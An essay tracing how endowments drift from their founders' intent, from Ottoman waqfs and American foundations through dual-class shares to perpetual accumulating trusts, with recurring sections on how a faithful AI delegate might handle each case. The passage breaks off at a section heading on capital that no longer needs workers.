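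These takeovers don't prove that waqfs had failed. Governments needed revenue, reformers wanted to weaken the clergy, and Europeans wanted to buy land and collect debts. Kuran accepts that all three groups exaggerated the waqfs' inefficiency, and that the officials who took over embezzled as well.

Several countries, including Turkey, Egypt, Morocco and Iran, later revived the waqf in a different form. A modern waqf is a legal person that can sue and be sued. A board may run it, thousands of small donors may fund it, and it can hold shares as well as land. The board can sell a farm that the founder gave and buy part of a factory. People might well call the board irresponsible if it kept an almost empty hostel open only out of deference to the founder.

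### If the manager had been an AI delegate

Suppose the founder of the caravanserai had appointed an AI delegate to run it, and that the delegate did exactly what the deed said. It would handle the various kinds of change quite differently from a human manager:

| How a waqf came to change | What a faithful delegate would do |
|---|---|
| The deed allowed an exchange of property | Make the exchange |
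| A judge approved a departure from the deed | Comply, if it accepts the judge's authority |
| The manager stretched or ignored the terms | Keep to the terms |
| The manager stole | Leave the money alone |
| Somebody lost the deed | Restore it from a copy |

A human manager might have let the empty inn decay, spent the money at the port and recorded it as repairs. A perfectly obedient AI delegate would have kept the inn ready for guests even though no merchants came. But it also would not have put a governor on the payroll of Hürrem's kitchen, and the poor of Jerusalem might have eaten better for two centuries. Such a delegate would prevent both theft and unauthorised adaptation, because both require a manager who is willing to depart from the deed.

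Nobody has measured how much of the waqf's flexibility came from disobedience and how much from deeds and judges. A founder could tell a delegate to support commerce by whatever means worked best, which would let it move the money to the port without disobeying. But the founder would have to think of this in advance, and Kuran's complaint is about founders who didn't.

Some endowments changed because their deeds were lost. In fourteenth-century Fez, the deed for property that supported a mosque and a hospital disappeared, and work on a wooden platform in the mosque stopped. A jurist told the manager to do whatever seemed necessary. If software had kept a copy of the deed, the manager would have had to keep following it.

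This history doesn't justify building delegates that cheat. Kuran argues that managers should have had a lawful way to change founders' instructions openly, rather than in secret as many of them did. An obedient delegate needs one even more, because it won't secretly change its instructions when no living person has the power to change them.

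## How did philanthropic foundations drift from their founders' intent?

The manager of a waqf worked from a detailed deed, and a judge could dismiss him for stealing. The trustees of an American foundation often have much vaguer instructions and answer to hardly anyone. Critics complain more about these foundations straying from their founders' wishes, known as founder drift, than about them following those wishes too closely.

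### Why nobody stops it

Drift usually takes several steps:

1. The founder writes a broad charter, perhaps to leave room for new problems, or perhaps without thinking much about it.
2. The founder dies and the board chooses its own new members. After a few rounds, none of them ever met the founder.
3. The board hires professional staff, who have their own ideas about which causes matter.
4. If the foundation strays, the family usually can't sue. Under the traditional rule, donors can enforce a restriction only if they kept a right to take the property back, and Leslie explains that keeping one can cost them the tax deduction.
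5. That leaves the state's attorney general. Most attorneys general have no separately funded charities bureau, and they are more likely to pursue trustees who steal than trustees who read a gift loosely.

The Uniform Trust Code and some courts now let donors sue. But when trustees ask a court to change the founder's terms, the judge may hear only one side. Goldman points out in *Just What the Doctor Ordered?* that trustees are supposed to speak for the founder, so people assume the founder would have wanted whatever the trustees request.

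### The Ford Foundation

Edsel Ford, son of the carmaker Henry Ford, started the Ford Foundation in 1936 with $25,000. Its charter set it up for "scientific, educational, and charitable purposes, all for the public welfare" (quoted in Ford and Walker, *The real story of how the Ford family and Ford Foundation ended...*). Bequests from father and son made it the largest foundation in the world.

Edsel Ford's son, Henry Ford II, became president of the Ford Foundation in 1943. He appointed the committee that wrote its mission statement, and he helped recruit trustees from outside the family, who came to outnumber the Fords. He was the last Ford on the board when he resigned in December 1976. In his resignation letter, he called the foundation "a creature of capitalism" and complained that its work hardly reflected this.

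Conservatives took the letter as proof that the staff had captured a capitalist's fortune. Capital Research Center's *Ford Abandons Detroit*, a hostile account, adds that the foundation gave only $698,000 to groups in the Fords' home city in 2005. Fleishman (2018), in *Puncturing the Myth of Henry Ford II's Foundation Resignation*, replies that a foundation can't depart from its donors' intent if they never stated it. In the same letter, Ford praised the foundation's "magnificent record of achievement". Three years earlier, he had blamed himself: "We lost control the minute we started to enlarge the Board."

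Fleishman is right that nobody broke an instruction. A charter whose only stated purpose is "the public welfare" permits almost any charitable programme, including one that its founders would have disliked. Henry Ford II had lost control of the foundation, and he had given most of that control away himself.

### The Buck Trust

Beryl Buck left much clearer instructions. When she died in 1975, her will put her oil shares in trust for the needy of Marin County, north of San Francisco, and for other charitable purposes "in that county". *The Buck Trust* (Dale, 1987) reports that her estate valued the shares at about $11.7 million for tax purposes. Four years later Shell bought the oil company, and the shares fetched $253 million.

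Marin was the second-richest county in the United States. The San Francisco Foundation, which distributed the Buck Trust's income, was soon giving Marin three times as much as the rest of the Bay Area combined. The foundation's *The Unique Challenge of the Buck Trust* concedes that some grants were questionable, including $20,000 for a homeowners' association with a members-only pool to hire a swimming coach.

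The foundation's rules let it redirect a gift if its distribution committee agreed unanimously. In January 1984 four members voted to do so, two voted against and one abstained, so the foundation asked a court to apply cy pres instead. A Marin County supervisor called the foundation's staff "grave-robbing bastards", while its supporters argued that Buck would have shared such an unexpected fortune with poorer neighbours.

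At the trial, which began in February 1986, the foundation's staff had to testify that their own grants in Marin were inefficient in order to show that the money would do more good elsewhere. This infuriated the charities that had received the grants. The foundation gave up in July and resigned as trustee. In August the judge kept the restriction, finding that Buck had wanted the money to stay in Marin no matter how much it was worth. The trust paid more than $12 million in legal fees, and a new Marin foundation took over.

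Spending some of the money in Oakland would probably have helped people who needed it more, but it would have betrayed Buck. All five of her wills had the same limit, and her lawyer said she knew the shares were worth far more than their market price. Her wording left the trustees some discretion, because it restricted where they spent the money but not who benefited. In 1987 the same judge considered 21 proposals for large projects to benefit "all humankind", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Charity Groups Vying for Buck's $438-Million Fund*.

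### The Barnes Foundation

Albert Barnes made a fortune from an antiseptic and spent much of it on modern paintings, including 181 Renoirs and 69 Cézannes. In 1922 he endowed a school in Merion, a suburb of Philadelphia, to teach people how to look at paintings. His terms required that after his death the collection stay exactly where he had left it, and forbade anyone to lend or sell the paintings. He despised the city's cultural elite and turned away many people who asked to visit.

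Barnes died in 1951. Goldman blames Barnes's investment restrictions and constant litigation for wearing down the endowment. In 2002 three Philadelphia foundations offered to help raise $150 million if the collection moved to the city centre and the board grew from five members to fifteen. Judge Stanley Ott approved the move in December 2004 as the least drastic change that would save the institution.

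The only opponents in court were three of the foundation's art students, who had no right of appeal. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Judge backs move by Barnes Gallery* (2004) reported that they and their lawyers spent about $30,000, while the foundation spent at least $1.5 million. The attorney general had a duty to test the plan, but Judge Ott complained that the office "merely sat as second chair" to the foundation's lawyer. The Los Angeles Times' *What the court didn't know* later reported that Pennsylvania had set aside $107 million for the Barnes before the final hearings, apparently without anyone telling Ott. When opponents tried to reopen the case, he ruled that they had no standing.

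The collection moved in 2012 to a building that recreates its old rooms. In 2023 the court also relaxed the ban on loans, generally allowing up to 20 paintings to be out at once for up to a year, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer's *What you need to know about changes to the Barnes Foundation* (2023).

The rescue benefited the public, since many more people can now see the paintings. Barnes would probably have objected, because it gave more power to the kind of people he had spent his life fighting. But he had also left his foundation too little money to follow his instructions forever. The court might have found a smaller change if someone with the money and the legal right to oppose the trustees had done so.

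### Robertson v. Princeton

In 1961 Marie Robertson, a supermarket heiress, gave $35 million for Princeton University's graduate school of public affairs to educate students for government service. *That the Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living* (Lechterman, 2023) recounts that Princeton read "government service" more loosely after she died in 1981. Federal jobs were shrinking, so the university also used her gift to prepare students for work with charities and private contractors.

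Three of her children sued Princeton in 2002, saying it had spent about $200 million in ways she never intended and had sent too few graduates into government. By June 2008 the fund had grown to more than $900 million.

The two sides settled that December, before trial. Princeton took sole control of the fund, which keeps its original purpose "as understood and interpreted by Princeton". According to The NonProfit Times' *Princeton, Foundation Settle Donor Intent Case*, the family's side received $40 million for legal fees and $50 million, plus interest, for a new foundation with the original charter. Princeton's legal costs also exceeded $40 million, so the dispute cost more than twice the original gift, ignoring inflation. No court decided whether Princeton had betrayed Robertson or sensibly updated her plan, and Princeton and the new foundation now each spend her money according to their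 own interpretation of the same purpose.

### How often does it happen?

Nobody seems to have counted how often foundations drift. The United States had 92,990 private foundations in 2011, according to tax figures that Lechterman cites, so a few famous disputes are weak evidence of what is typical. Fleishman thinks evidence of a general tendency is scarce, and says that many of the largest foundations have stayed faithful to their founders' intent. But he is defending perpetual foundations and offers no count either.

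Court cases are a poor guide to drift because they overrepresent bitter disputes and miss foundations that changed course without anyone noticing or having the right to sue. Dale found that nobody knew how often community foundations had used their internal powers to redirect gifts. A proper study would take a sample of old foundations with specific charters and compare each charter with a century of grants. This method wouldn't reveal drift at foundations like Ford's, whose charter rules out so little.

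### Whose wishes should count?

Defenders of donor intent say that a charity which accepts money on conditions has made a promise, and that people will give less if charities break such promises. Charities advertise as though donors care. A few months after the Buck ruling, a national association of community foundations ran an advertisement promising donors a gift "always carrying out the purpose you originally established", without mentioning the power to change that purpose. Still, Dale knew of no data showing that broken restrictions discourage giving, and suggested checking whether donations fell in Britain after a 1960 law made gifts easier to redirect.

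Lechterman starts from the opposite worry, that donors keep influencing the living after they die. Living citizens put up with one another's charitable choices partly because each can make their own, but they can't influence the dead in return. He doesn't think this makes charitable trusts a form of colonial rule, since the trusts pay for only part of what charities do and a legislature can override them. His more serious objection is that the dead are bad at judging what later people will need. In 1851, for example, Bryan Mullanphy of St. Louis left money for poor travellers on their way to settle the West, and within a few decades they had mostly stopped coming.

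Lechterman therefore distinguishes instructions that rest on a false prediction from those that are merely controversial. Robertson may have thought that elected governments should rely on well-trained officials rather than contractors. Events didn't prove that view wrong, and a university that has to follow it may learn something from it. Lechterman would let founders choose narrow purposes and long lifespans, but would subject perpetual trusts to periodic reviews that could change only obsolete terms. At present a court acts only if somebody brings a case, so he suggests auditing a sample of trusts, as tax authorities do with taxpayers.

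Periodic review is a good idea, but reviewers would find it hard to distinguish obsolete terms from a founder's principles. Princeton thought changes in the job market had made Robertson's terms obsolete, while her children thought the university was abandoning her principles. Reviewers would have to settle the same argument, though probably for less than the $80 million spent on that dispute.

Leslie would instead put a time limit on restrictions and let donors and their heirs enforce them until then. But people who can enforce a dead donor's wishes may use that power for their own benefit. In 1949 the painter Georgia O'Keeffe gave 101 artworks to Fisk University in Nashville. She forbade Fisk ever to sell any of them, and required it to show them against walls painted white or another very light colour of her choosing. Sixty years later Fisk was nearly bankrupt. It spent six years in court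 to win permission to sell a half share in the collection for $30 million. During the case, a museum that had inherited from O'Keeffe objected to any sale, then offered to drop its objection if Fisk sold it one of the best paintings at a deep discount.

### Closing before the founder is forgotten

John Olin, who made his money in chemicals and ammunition, concluded from Henry Ford II's resignation that if the Ford Foundation could stray with a Ford on its board, his own foundation could stray after he died. He told his trustees to spend everything within their working lifetimes. Inside Philanthropy's *Ford and the Fords* reports that Olin's foundation made its last grants in 2005.

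The Gates Foundation has also moved up its closing date. Lechterman describes an earlier plan to close it 50 years after Bill Gates, Melinda Gates and Warren Buffett had all died. In 2025 it decided to close by 2045, the year Bill Gates turns 90, so he may well live to supervise most of its spending.

A closing date lets people who knew the founder make most of the decisions, though they may still change their minds. But Fleishman fears that if donors abandon perpetual foundations, the country will lose its main source of long-term funding for new institutions, and Lechterman notes that some projects need decades to show results. The argument for closing early is strongest when the founder cares about a particular cause or ideology, as Olin did.

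### Replacing the trustees with a delegate

A founder who distrusts future trustees might prefer to appoint a faithful AI delegate, which wouldn't recruit outsiders to the board or take up other causes. In Marin it would have spent only within the county from the start, saving the trust $12 million in legal fees. At the Barnes it would presumably have refused the $150 million and sold whatever the founder's terms allowed. Ott doubted that such sales would raise enough, so the delegate might have preserved the arrangement of the paintings until it could no longer pay for security. At the Ford Foundation it would have had no clear instructions to follow.

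A delegate would also have had no reason to raise the questions the San Francisco Foundation raised. Human trustees can notice that a gift has become absurd, vote on it and ask a court for help. If a delegate holds every seat on the board, someone outside has to notice instead, and the law of standing usually bars outsiders from going to court.

The delegate might be better used to argue the founder's side. When living trustees wanted to change the terms, it could search the founder's letters and argue against the change at little cost, and a judge would decide. This would have helped in the Barnes case, where nobody with full rights in court opposed the trustees. The delegate would need a strict budget, because one that had a large endowment and never tired could make every reasonable change as expensive as the Robertson case.

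In 2015 Darren Walker, then president of the Ford Foundation, used Henry Ford II's phrase "creature of capitalism" to support a new focus on inequality, arguing that a foundation that owes its existence to capitalism should help fix capitalism's failings. An AI delegate could drift in the same way if a newer model reinterpreted a founder's letters as creatively, and choosing that model would be much like appointing a trustee.

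Small changes could add up. Suppose the delegate gets a new model every two years, and each model decides 2% of grant applications differently from the one before. If those changes never cancel out, after 60 years only about 55% of decisions would match the first model's (0.98 to the 30th power). Nobody would resign in protest, and there might be no split vote to alert an attorney general.

This kind of drift is easier to measure than drift in a board. The founder could leave a few hundred sample applications with her decisions. An auditor could then test each new model against those decisions as well as against its predecessor, although a model that matched them all would also repeat her mistakes.

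## How do companies end a founder's control?

Henry Ford II lost control of his family's foundation after outsiders came to outnumber the Fords on its board. A founder who sells shares in her company runs a similar risk, because shareholders elect the directors and the directors can dismiss her. Many founders protect themselves with dual-class shares. The founder keeps shares that carry extra votes, often ten each, and the public buys shares with one vote each. *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (Bebchuk and Kastiel, 2017) lists Ford Motor, Google, Facebook and Nike among the companies that have them.

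These structures have become much more common. In 2025, 41% of American initial public offerings (IPOs), in which a company first sells shares to the public, involved more than one class of shares, compared with an average of about 10% over the previous 45 years, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

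### How a tenth of the shares can outvote the rest

Suppose a company has 100 million shares. The founder owns 10 million with ten votes each, and the public owns 90 million with one vote each. She has 100 million of the 190 million votes, so 10% of the equity gives her about 53% of the votes.

More generally, if she owns a fraction *s* of the equity and each of her shares carries *n* votes, her fraction of the votes is

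ns / (ns + 1 − s)

If a founder's shares carry *n* votes each and all other shares carry one, she holds more than half the votes whenever her fraction of the shares, *s*, is greater than 1/(n + 1). With ten votes a share, she keeps control until her stake falls to about 9.1%. With 100 votes a share, a stake of about 1% is enough. Elizabeth Holmes had 100 votes a share at the blood-testing company Theranos, according to Lorant's *Placing Limits on Dual-Class Stock*. If a founder with a 9.1% stake wastes $100 million of the company's money on a pet project, she bears about $9 million of the loss and the other shareholders bear about $91 million.

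SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, lacks even this floor. It merged with his AI company, xAI, in February 2026 and went public in June. Under the charter described in its prospectus, the *S-1/A*, holders of the ten-vote Class B shares elect 51% of the directors for as long as any Class B shares exist. Musk could therefore sell most of his stake and still choose most of the board, provided he kept a majority of the remaining Class B shares. He can also vote 1.3 billion shares that he hasn't earned yet. He earns a billion of these only if SpaceX reaches certain market values and establishes a permanent colony of a million people on Mars.

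### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause in a company's charter ends the extra votes, usually by turning each of the founder's shares into an ordinary one. Several events can trigger it:

| Trigger | An example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A date | Ten years after the IPO | It may remove a founder who is still the best leader |
| Falling ownership | Her stake drops below 10% of the equity | She can stay at 11% for decades |
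| Departure | She stops working as an executive | She can stay in the job after she has become bad at it |
| Death or incapacity | She dies, or a court finds her incompetent | She may live to 95, and incapacity is hard to prove |
| Transfer | She sells the shares | The charter may exempt her heirs |

A date is the only one of these triggers that the founder can't postpone and nobody has to prove. Incapacity is particularly hard to prove, as investors in the media company Viacom discovered. Viacom adopted dual-class shares in 1990, when its controlling shareholder, Sumner Redstone, was among the most successful people in Hollywood. By 2016 he was 93, and the company's former chief executive alleged in a lawsuit that Redstone could no longer stand, read, write or speak coherently. Bebchuk and Kastiel recount that Redstone gave no answer at a deposition when asked for his original family name.

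Public investors owned about 90% of Viacom's equity and had no say in the dispute. The two sides settled that August, before any court ruled on whether Redstone was competent, and he kept control. A ruling against him wouldn't have ended his shares' extra votes. The shares would have stayed for decades in an irrevocable trust, and most of its trustees had no proven experience of leading a large public company.

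### What happens to the votes at death

SpaceX's Class B shares lose their extra votes when the holder sells them or hands voting control to someone else. But the charter exempts transfers to family members, to certain trusts, and for "certain estate or succession planning purposes", so Musk's heirs could probably keep ten votes a share. Bebchuk and Kastiel (2026), in *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX's Governance*, presume that control would pass to his heirs or to whoever manages his trusts, and note that the prospectus doesn't identify them. The heirs would presumably lose his unearned shares, which depend on his continued employment, but the shares already in his trusts would still carry well over half the votes.

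Snap, the company behind Snapchat, went public in 2017 with a structure that gave its two founders control for life. They were 26 and 28, so Bebchuk and Kastiel expected them to stay in control for perhaps fifty years or more.

The AI company Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026 with a different design. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by its seven co-founders will hold a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters but no right to profits. The founders can therefore give away nearly all their other shares without losing control. Lichtenberg reports that the Class F share disappears once the founders' company has had fewer than three of the seven as members for 90 days. If a founder who dies counts as having left, this control would end after the fifth death or departure and would not pass to the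 founders' children.

Anthropic also has a Class T share, which has no expiry date. It belongs to a trust and lets the trustees, who are supposed to have no financial stake in the company, elect a majority of the board. New trustees can replace old ones indefinitely, so this arrangement doesn't depend on anyone's lifespan. It resembles a philanthropic foundation more than a founder's shares, and like a foundation, it could drift from its original purpose over several generations of trustees.

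### Does a founder's control get worse with age?

Bebchuk and Kastiel argue that the case for a founder's control weakens as the years pass. Investors accept her extra votes because she seems to be the best person to run the company. Twenty years later, her skills may have faded or the business may have changed, and an heir may lack her talent. Founders also tend to sell shares over time to diversify their wealth or pay for other projects, so they bear less of the cost of their mistakes.

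The founder still has good reason to keep her extra votes. Suppose she owns 10% of a company worth $10 billion, and switching to one vote per share would make it worth $11 billion. She would gain $100 million and the other shareholders $900 million. If control is worth more than $100 million to her, in pay or influence or pride, she will refuse. Bebchuk and Kastiel therefore want companies to set an end date for the founder's extra votes when they go public, perhaps ten or fifteen years later. She could keep them beyond that date only if a majority of the shareholders unconnected to her agreed.

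Studies of how investors value these companies mostly fit this argument. *The Life Cycle of Dual-Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2024) compared American dual-class and single-class firms from 1980 to 2019. Dual-class firms had higher valuations on average when they went public, but the premium tended to fade as they aged, possibly because the gap between the insiders' votes and their share of the equity widened. In an earlier version of the study, with data up to 2015, the premium disappeared about six years after the IPO, according to Notre Dame's Mendoza College of Business.

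*Sticking around Too Long?* (Kim and Michaely, 2019) compared the performance and market valuation of dual-class and single-class firms using data from 1971 to 2015. Young dual-class firms were at least as efficient as young single-class ones, but mature dual-class firms did worse than their single-class counterparts on profit margins, innovation and labour productivity. Investors also paid a larger premium for shares with more votes as firms aged. This suggests that control becomes more valuable to whoever holds the votes even as the company does worse.

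The averages combine two different groups of firms. In *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firms* (2018), the earlier version of the Cremers study, firms that started out at a premium showed no sign of harm from their dual-class shares for at least the first decade, while firms that started out at a discount stayed there. The study suggests that a mandatory sunset might help the discounted firms. But investors had marked those firms down from the start, so age wasn't the problem, and a ten-year sunset would leave shareholders with a bad arrangement for ten years.

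### Firms with and without sunsets

Robert Jackson, then a commissioner of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), warned in his 2018 speech *Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* that permanent control would create "corporate royalty". His staff compared 71 dual-class IPOs that had sunset clauses with 86 that did not, all from the previous 15 years. *SEC commissioner calls for curb on dual-class 'forever' shares* (IAS Plus, 2018) reports that the firms without sunsets traded at a significant discount seven or more years after going public. Olshan's *SEC Commissioner Lends Historical Perspective to Perpetual Dual-Class Stock Debate* adds that firms gained value when they dropped dual-class shares.

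This is weaker evidence for sunset clauses than it looks. Only firms from roughly the first half of the period could have been public for seven years, so the main result rests on part of a small sample. Founders also chose whether to accept a sunset, and those who accepted one may have treated shareholders better in other ways. Kim and Michaely found that most sunset clauses firms adopt are ineffective. If the clauses do little, the discount may have more to do with the kind of founder who refuses a sunset clause.

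Selection affects the other studies too. A founder can demand extra votes most easily when investors are excited about her company, and their excitement would probably fade with time whatever the voting rules. Comparing dual-class firms with similar single-class firms helps, but it can't fully separate the effect of the extra votes from that of having a founder investors were unusually keen to back.

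Defenders of founder control think its critics underrate exceptional people. Sonnenfeld and Tian (2026), in *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*, point to Warren Buffett at Berkshire Hathaway and to the founders of Google, whose extra votes let them fund projects that took a decade to pay off. They also argue that a controlling founder solves the old problem of hired managers who answer to nobody because the company has so many small shareholders. *Why Dual-Class Stock* (2018), a reply to Jackson, presents dual-class shares as a response to changes in corporate governance since the 1980s, including the changing role of institutional investors.

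Ritter's figures give the defenders some support. Since 1980, dual-class technology companies have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years on the market, while single-class ones trailed by 2.4 points. Three years of returns are a reason to let founders start with extra votes, but they don't justify letting founders keep those votes for fifty years. A better objection to a fixed end date is that a founder with two years of control left might avoid a project that needs ten. A renewal vote reduces this problem, because she can ask the other shareholders for more time before she starts the project.

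It is fairly clear that the advantages of founder control tend to shrink, but it is unclear how fast. In the early version of the Cremers study, the average premium disappeared after about six years, but the firms that started at a premium showed no harm for at least a decade. A sunset of either seven or fifteen years is defensible.

### What stock exchanges require

The New York Stock Exchange prohibited dual-class shares for about sixty years, until the mid-1980s. American exchanges now allow them and don't require a sunset clause. In 2017 these shares were still barred or rare in Britain and Hong Kong, but both have since relaxed their rules.

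Jackson asked the American exchanges to require sunsets, and large investors have continued to press for them. The Council of Institutional Investors, whose members include public pension funds, has petitioned the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq to make newly listed companies adopt equal voting within seven years. A company could keep unequal voting for longer only if each class of shareholders approved, which would give public shareholders a veto. The council made the same request to SpaceX in *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), a letter in which it objected that Musk's extra votes had no time limit. The council also reported that a growing share of dual-class companies adopt a time limit voluntarily.

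Nasdaq relaxes some of its rules for a "controlled company", in which one person or group holds most of the votes. Such companies don't need a majority of independent directors, even though their public shareholders have the least power to replace the board. SpaceX and Anthropic both describe themselves as controlled companies, and SpaceX planned to use the exemption.

### When a delegate holds the votes

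A founder might use these structures to keep running her company after she dies. Suppose she leaves her ten-vote shares to a family trust and requires its human manager to follow an AI system trained on her papers, as Murphy suggests for ordinary trusts. If the company's charter had exceptions as broad as SpaceX's, the shares might keep their extra votes, and the AI delegate would then choose most of the directors. Investors who backed her for her talent would depend on software's guesses about what she would have done.

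Most people's delegates will control nothing as valuable as a company, but they too can keep wide powers after the reasons for granting them are gone. A woman of 60 may sensibly let her delegate manage all her savings because she can check its work and dismiss it. At 85 she may no longer be able to do either. By then others may want the delegate to continue, such as the company that charges for it or a son whose rent it pays. Investors have the most influence over a founder's votes before they buy shares. A bank is in a similar position when the woman first asks it to give her delegate access to her account, and it could insist on an end date then.

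## Could capital managed for the dead grow without limit?

Suppose the woman of 60 dies and her delegate keeps investing her savings. Living owners spend some of what they earn, and their heirs often spend more. Her delegate has no reason to spend anything unless she told it to. If it reinvests every dollar, her fund may grow faster than other people's wealth, and after enough time funds like hers might own a large part of the economy.

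### The arithmetic of a growing share

A fund can grow a thousandfold and still matter less than it used to, if other people's wealth grows faster. What counts is its share of all wealth. If the fund earns *r* a year after costs, taxes and payouts, and all wealth grows by *g* a year, then *t* years multiply its share by

((1 + r) / (1 + g))^t

With *r* at 5% and *g* at 3%, a century multiplies the share by about 6.8. Fairly ordinary costs and taxes cut that sharply:

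| What leaves the fund over the century | Its share is multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.8 |
| A management fee that lowers the return to 4% | 2.6 |
| A 40% tax at each of three deaths | 1.5 |
| Both the fee and the tax | 0.6 |
| The whole return, paid out every year | 0.05 |

The formula assumes that the fund is too small to affect *g*. For a large fund, *g* should be the growth rate of everyone else's wealth, and the formula then gives the change in the ratio of the fund's wealth to theirs. If the fund grows at 5% a year and everyone else's wealth at 3%, a fund that starts with a millionth of all wealth would need about 720 years to own as much as everyone else combined.

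### Peter Thellusson's will

Peter Thellusson, one of the richest merchant bankers in England, died in 1797 and left about £600,000 in trust. The Scottish Law Commission's *Discussion Paper on Accumulation of Income and Lifetime of Private Trusts* (2010) describes his terms. The trustees had to reinvest all the income in land until his three sons and six grandsons, including twins who were not yet born, had died. The eldest male descendant of each son would then receive a third of the fortune. According to the report of the first lawsuit, the fund would pass £19 million in 70 years at 5% a year.

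The family went to court within nine months. The Lord Chancellor, Lord Loughborough, called the will "unkind" and "illiberal", but in 1799 he upheld it because it satisfied the rule against perpetuities. He then took a bill to Parliament to stop anyone else from making a similar will. According to the official notes to the *Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009*, people feared that such private fortunes might compromise the nation's economic independence or even threaten the power of the Crown.

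The Accumulations Act 1800 let a trust accumulate income for only one of four periods:

- the life of the person who made the gift
- 21 years after that person's death
- the childhood of anyone alive or conceived at the death
- the childhood of anyone who would otherwise be entitled to the income

A trust could still last for a century, but after the permitted period it had to pay out its income. The Act did not apply to Thellusson's own will, which the House of Lords upheld in 1805.

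The last of the grandsons died in 1856. By 1859 the estate was worth little more than half a million pounds, less than Thellusson had left. Historians usually blame the litigation, which lasted about 60 years, produced more than 950 court orders and cost about £150,000.

But legal costs can't be the whole explanation. A later Lord Chancellor said the estate had produced nearly £20,000 a year when Thellusson died, which is about 3.3% of £600,000. Reinvested at that rate, the money would have grown to about £4 million by 1856. Even if the trustees had paid the entire £150,000 on the first day, that would explain only about £1 million of the shortfall. The rest presumably went on other expenses or bad investments.

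England and Wales have since dropped the limit on accumulation for private trusts, and Scotland followed in 2024. *The Lurking Rule Against Accumulations of Income* (Sitkoff, 2006) suggested that the old rule might become relevant again in the United States, because perpetual trusts are more likely than ordinary ones to accumulate income.

### Franklin, Holdeen and Burt

Benjamin Franklin, who died in 1790, left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia to lend to young tradesmen, with the interest added to the funds. Neither city could spend any of the money for 100 years, and both had to spend all of it after 200 years. Franklin counted on 5% a year, which would turn £1,000 into about £131,000 in a century. He expected each city to spend £100,000 of that and the rest to grow to about £4 million by 1990.

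By then Philadelphia had about $2 million and Boston about $4.5 million, a difference that Billy Penn (2023) attributes to management. Over two centuries, that is a difference in growth of only about 0.4 percentage points a year. If Boston made its first withdrawal on the scale Franklin planned, its fund grew by roughly 4% a year in dollars. The American economy grew by about 5% a year, so even Boston's fund shrank relative to the economy.

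Boston then spent years in court over who should get the money. As Nealon (1993) reported, the state's highest court ruled that it belonged to the city and the state rather than to a technical school named after Franklin. According to Mental Floss, the school still got the $4.5 million in 1994.

Jonathan Holdeen, a New York lawyer, wanted to go further than Franklin, and in 1936 he set up a trust for Hartwick College that would mature in 2936. Longreads' *Trust Issues* (2011) quotes a 1961 warning in the New York Times that its accumulated interest "could ultimately shatter the nation's financial structure". Marginal Revolution's *The magic of compound interest?* (2011) points out that a trust could be enormous in the 29th century and still be small relative to the economy.

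Holdeen also put $2.8 million into charitable trusts that were to grow for 500 to 1,000 years and then pay all the expenses of Pennsylvania's government. Mises Wire's *The Future of Freedom Fund* reproduces a newspaper account of the legal disputes. The federal tax authorities challenged the trusts for decades and lost in 1975. But Holdeen had named the Unitarian Universalist Church as a beneficiary, on the understanding that it would take a tiny part of the income. After he died, the church sued for all the income, arguing that the trusts would eventually absorb all the world's money and give his descendants unimaginable power. In 1977 a judge agreed, calling the scheme "visionary, unreasonable and socially and economically unsound". The trusts had grown to more than $20 million, and then paid the church about $1 million a year. At that payout rate, the trusts' share of the economy had probably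 stopped growing.

Wellington Burt, a Michigan lumber magnate who died in 1919, delayed his family's inheritance until 21 years after the death of the last grandchild born in his lifetime. His heirs split $100 million after 92 years, according to a headline listed in gwern.net's *‘perpetuities’ directory*. Estimates of his original fortune start at around $40 million, which would mean it grew only about 1% a year. Readers of The Faculty Lounge's *Remote Descendants and the Real Beneficiaries of Long-Term Trusts* (2011) offered different guesses about the cause. One thought the trustees had "robbed the beneficiaries blind", while another suspected that too much of the money had stayed in the family lumber business.

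### What AI managers would change

A delegate could remove some of these obstacles. If it charged almost nothing, the fund would avoid the fee that cuts the growth of its share over a century from 6.8 times to 2.6 times. The delegate could also keep complete accounts, which would make theft harder. It would have no reason to keep a fortune in lumber unless the owner had ordered it to, and it could wait indefinitely.

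Good management wouldn't have saved Holdeen's plan, though. His trusts had grown about sevenfold, and the church won its case by pointing to what would happen if they kept growing. AI may also make lawsuits cheaper for trustees to defend, but it will make them cheaper for disappointed relatives to bring.

In the table above, three owners die in turn, and each death triggers the estate tax. A perpetual trust might pay the tax only once, and the fund's share would then grow 4.1 times in a century instead of 1.5 times. A government could slow such a fund as much as three deaths would by taxing it at about 1.5% of its value every year.

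### Should the dead be allowed to save?

On the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson argues that great deference to distant ancestors would be "efficient", meaning it would pass economists' usual cost-benefit test. He thinks many people would gladly create trusts that grew long after their death and then paid distant descendants for small favours, such as remembering their names or praying to their gods. In one imagined history, early trusts grow a billionfold by 1800 and dominate the economy. If they started in 3000 BC, they would need a return of only about 0.4% a year to grow that much.

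One reader objected that this isn't a trade, because people who don't exist yet can't refuse the offer or bargain over the terms. They could still be better off if the ancestor would otherwise have spent the money on herself. But if she would have left it to her family anyway, the conditions only make her gift worth less to them.

Other readers doubted that such trusts would survive. Henry VIII took the property of England's monasteries in the 1530s, and any fund that dominated an economy would tempt a government to do the same. Trustees can also lose interest. William of Wykeham founded New College, Oxford, in 1379 largely so that ten chaplains would pray for his soul. One reader quoted Richard Dawkins as writing that the college now has one chaplain and says two prayers a year for Wykeham.

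A comment on *A rational altruist punch in the stomach*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites an estimate that 99% of institutions fail in any century. That looks too high for endowments, since about a fifth of Ottoman cash waqfs lasted more than a century. But if funds for the dead survived at that rate, the failed ones lost everything, and each survivor multiplied its share by 6.8 in a century, the whole group's share would grow only about 1.4 times.

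### If capital no longer needs workers

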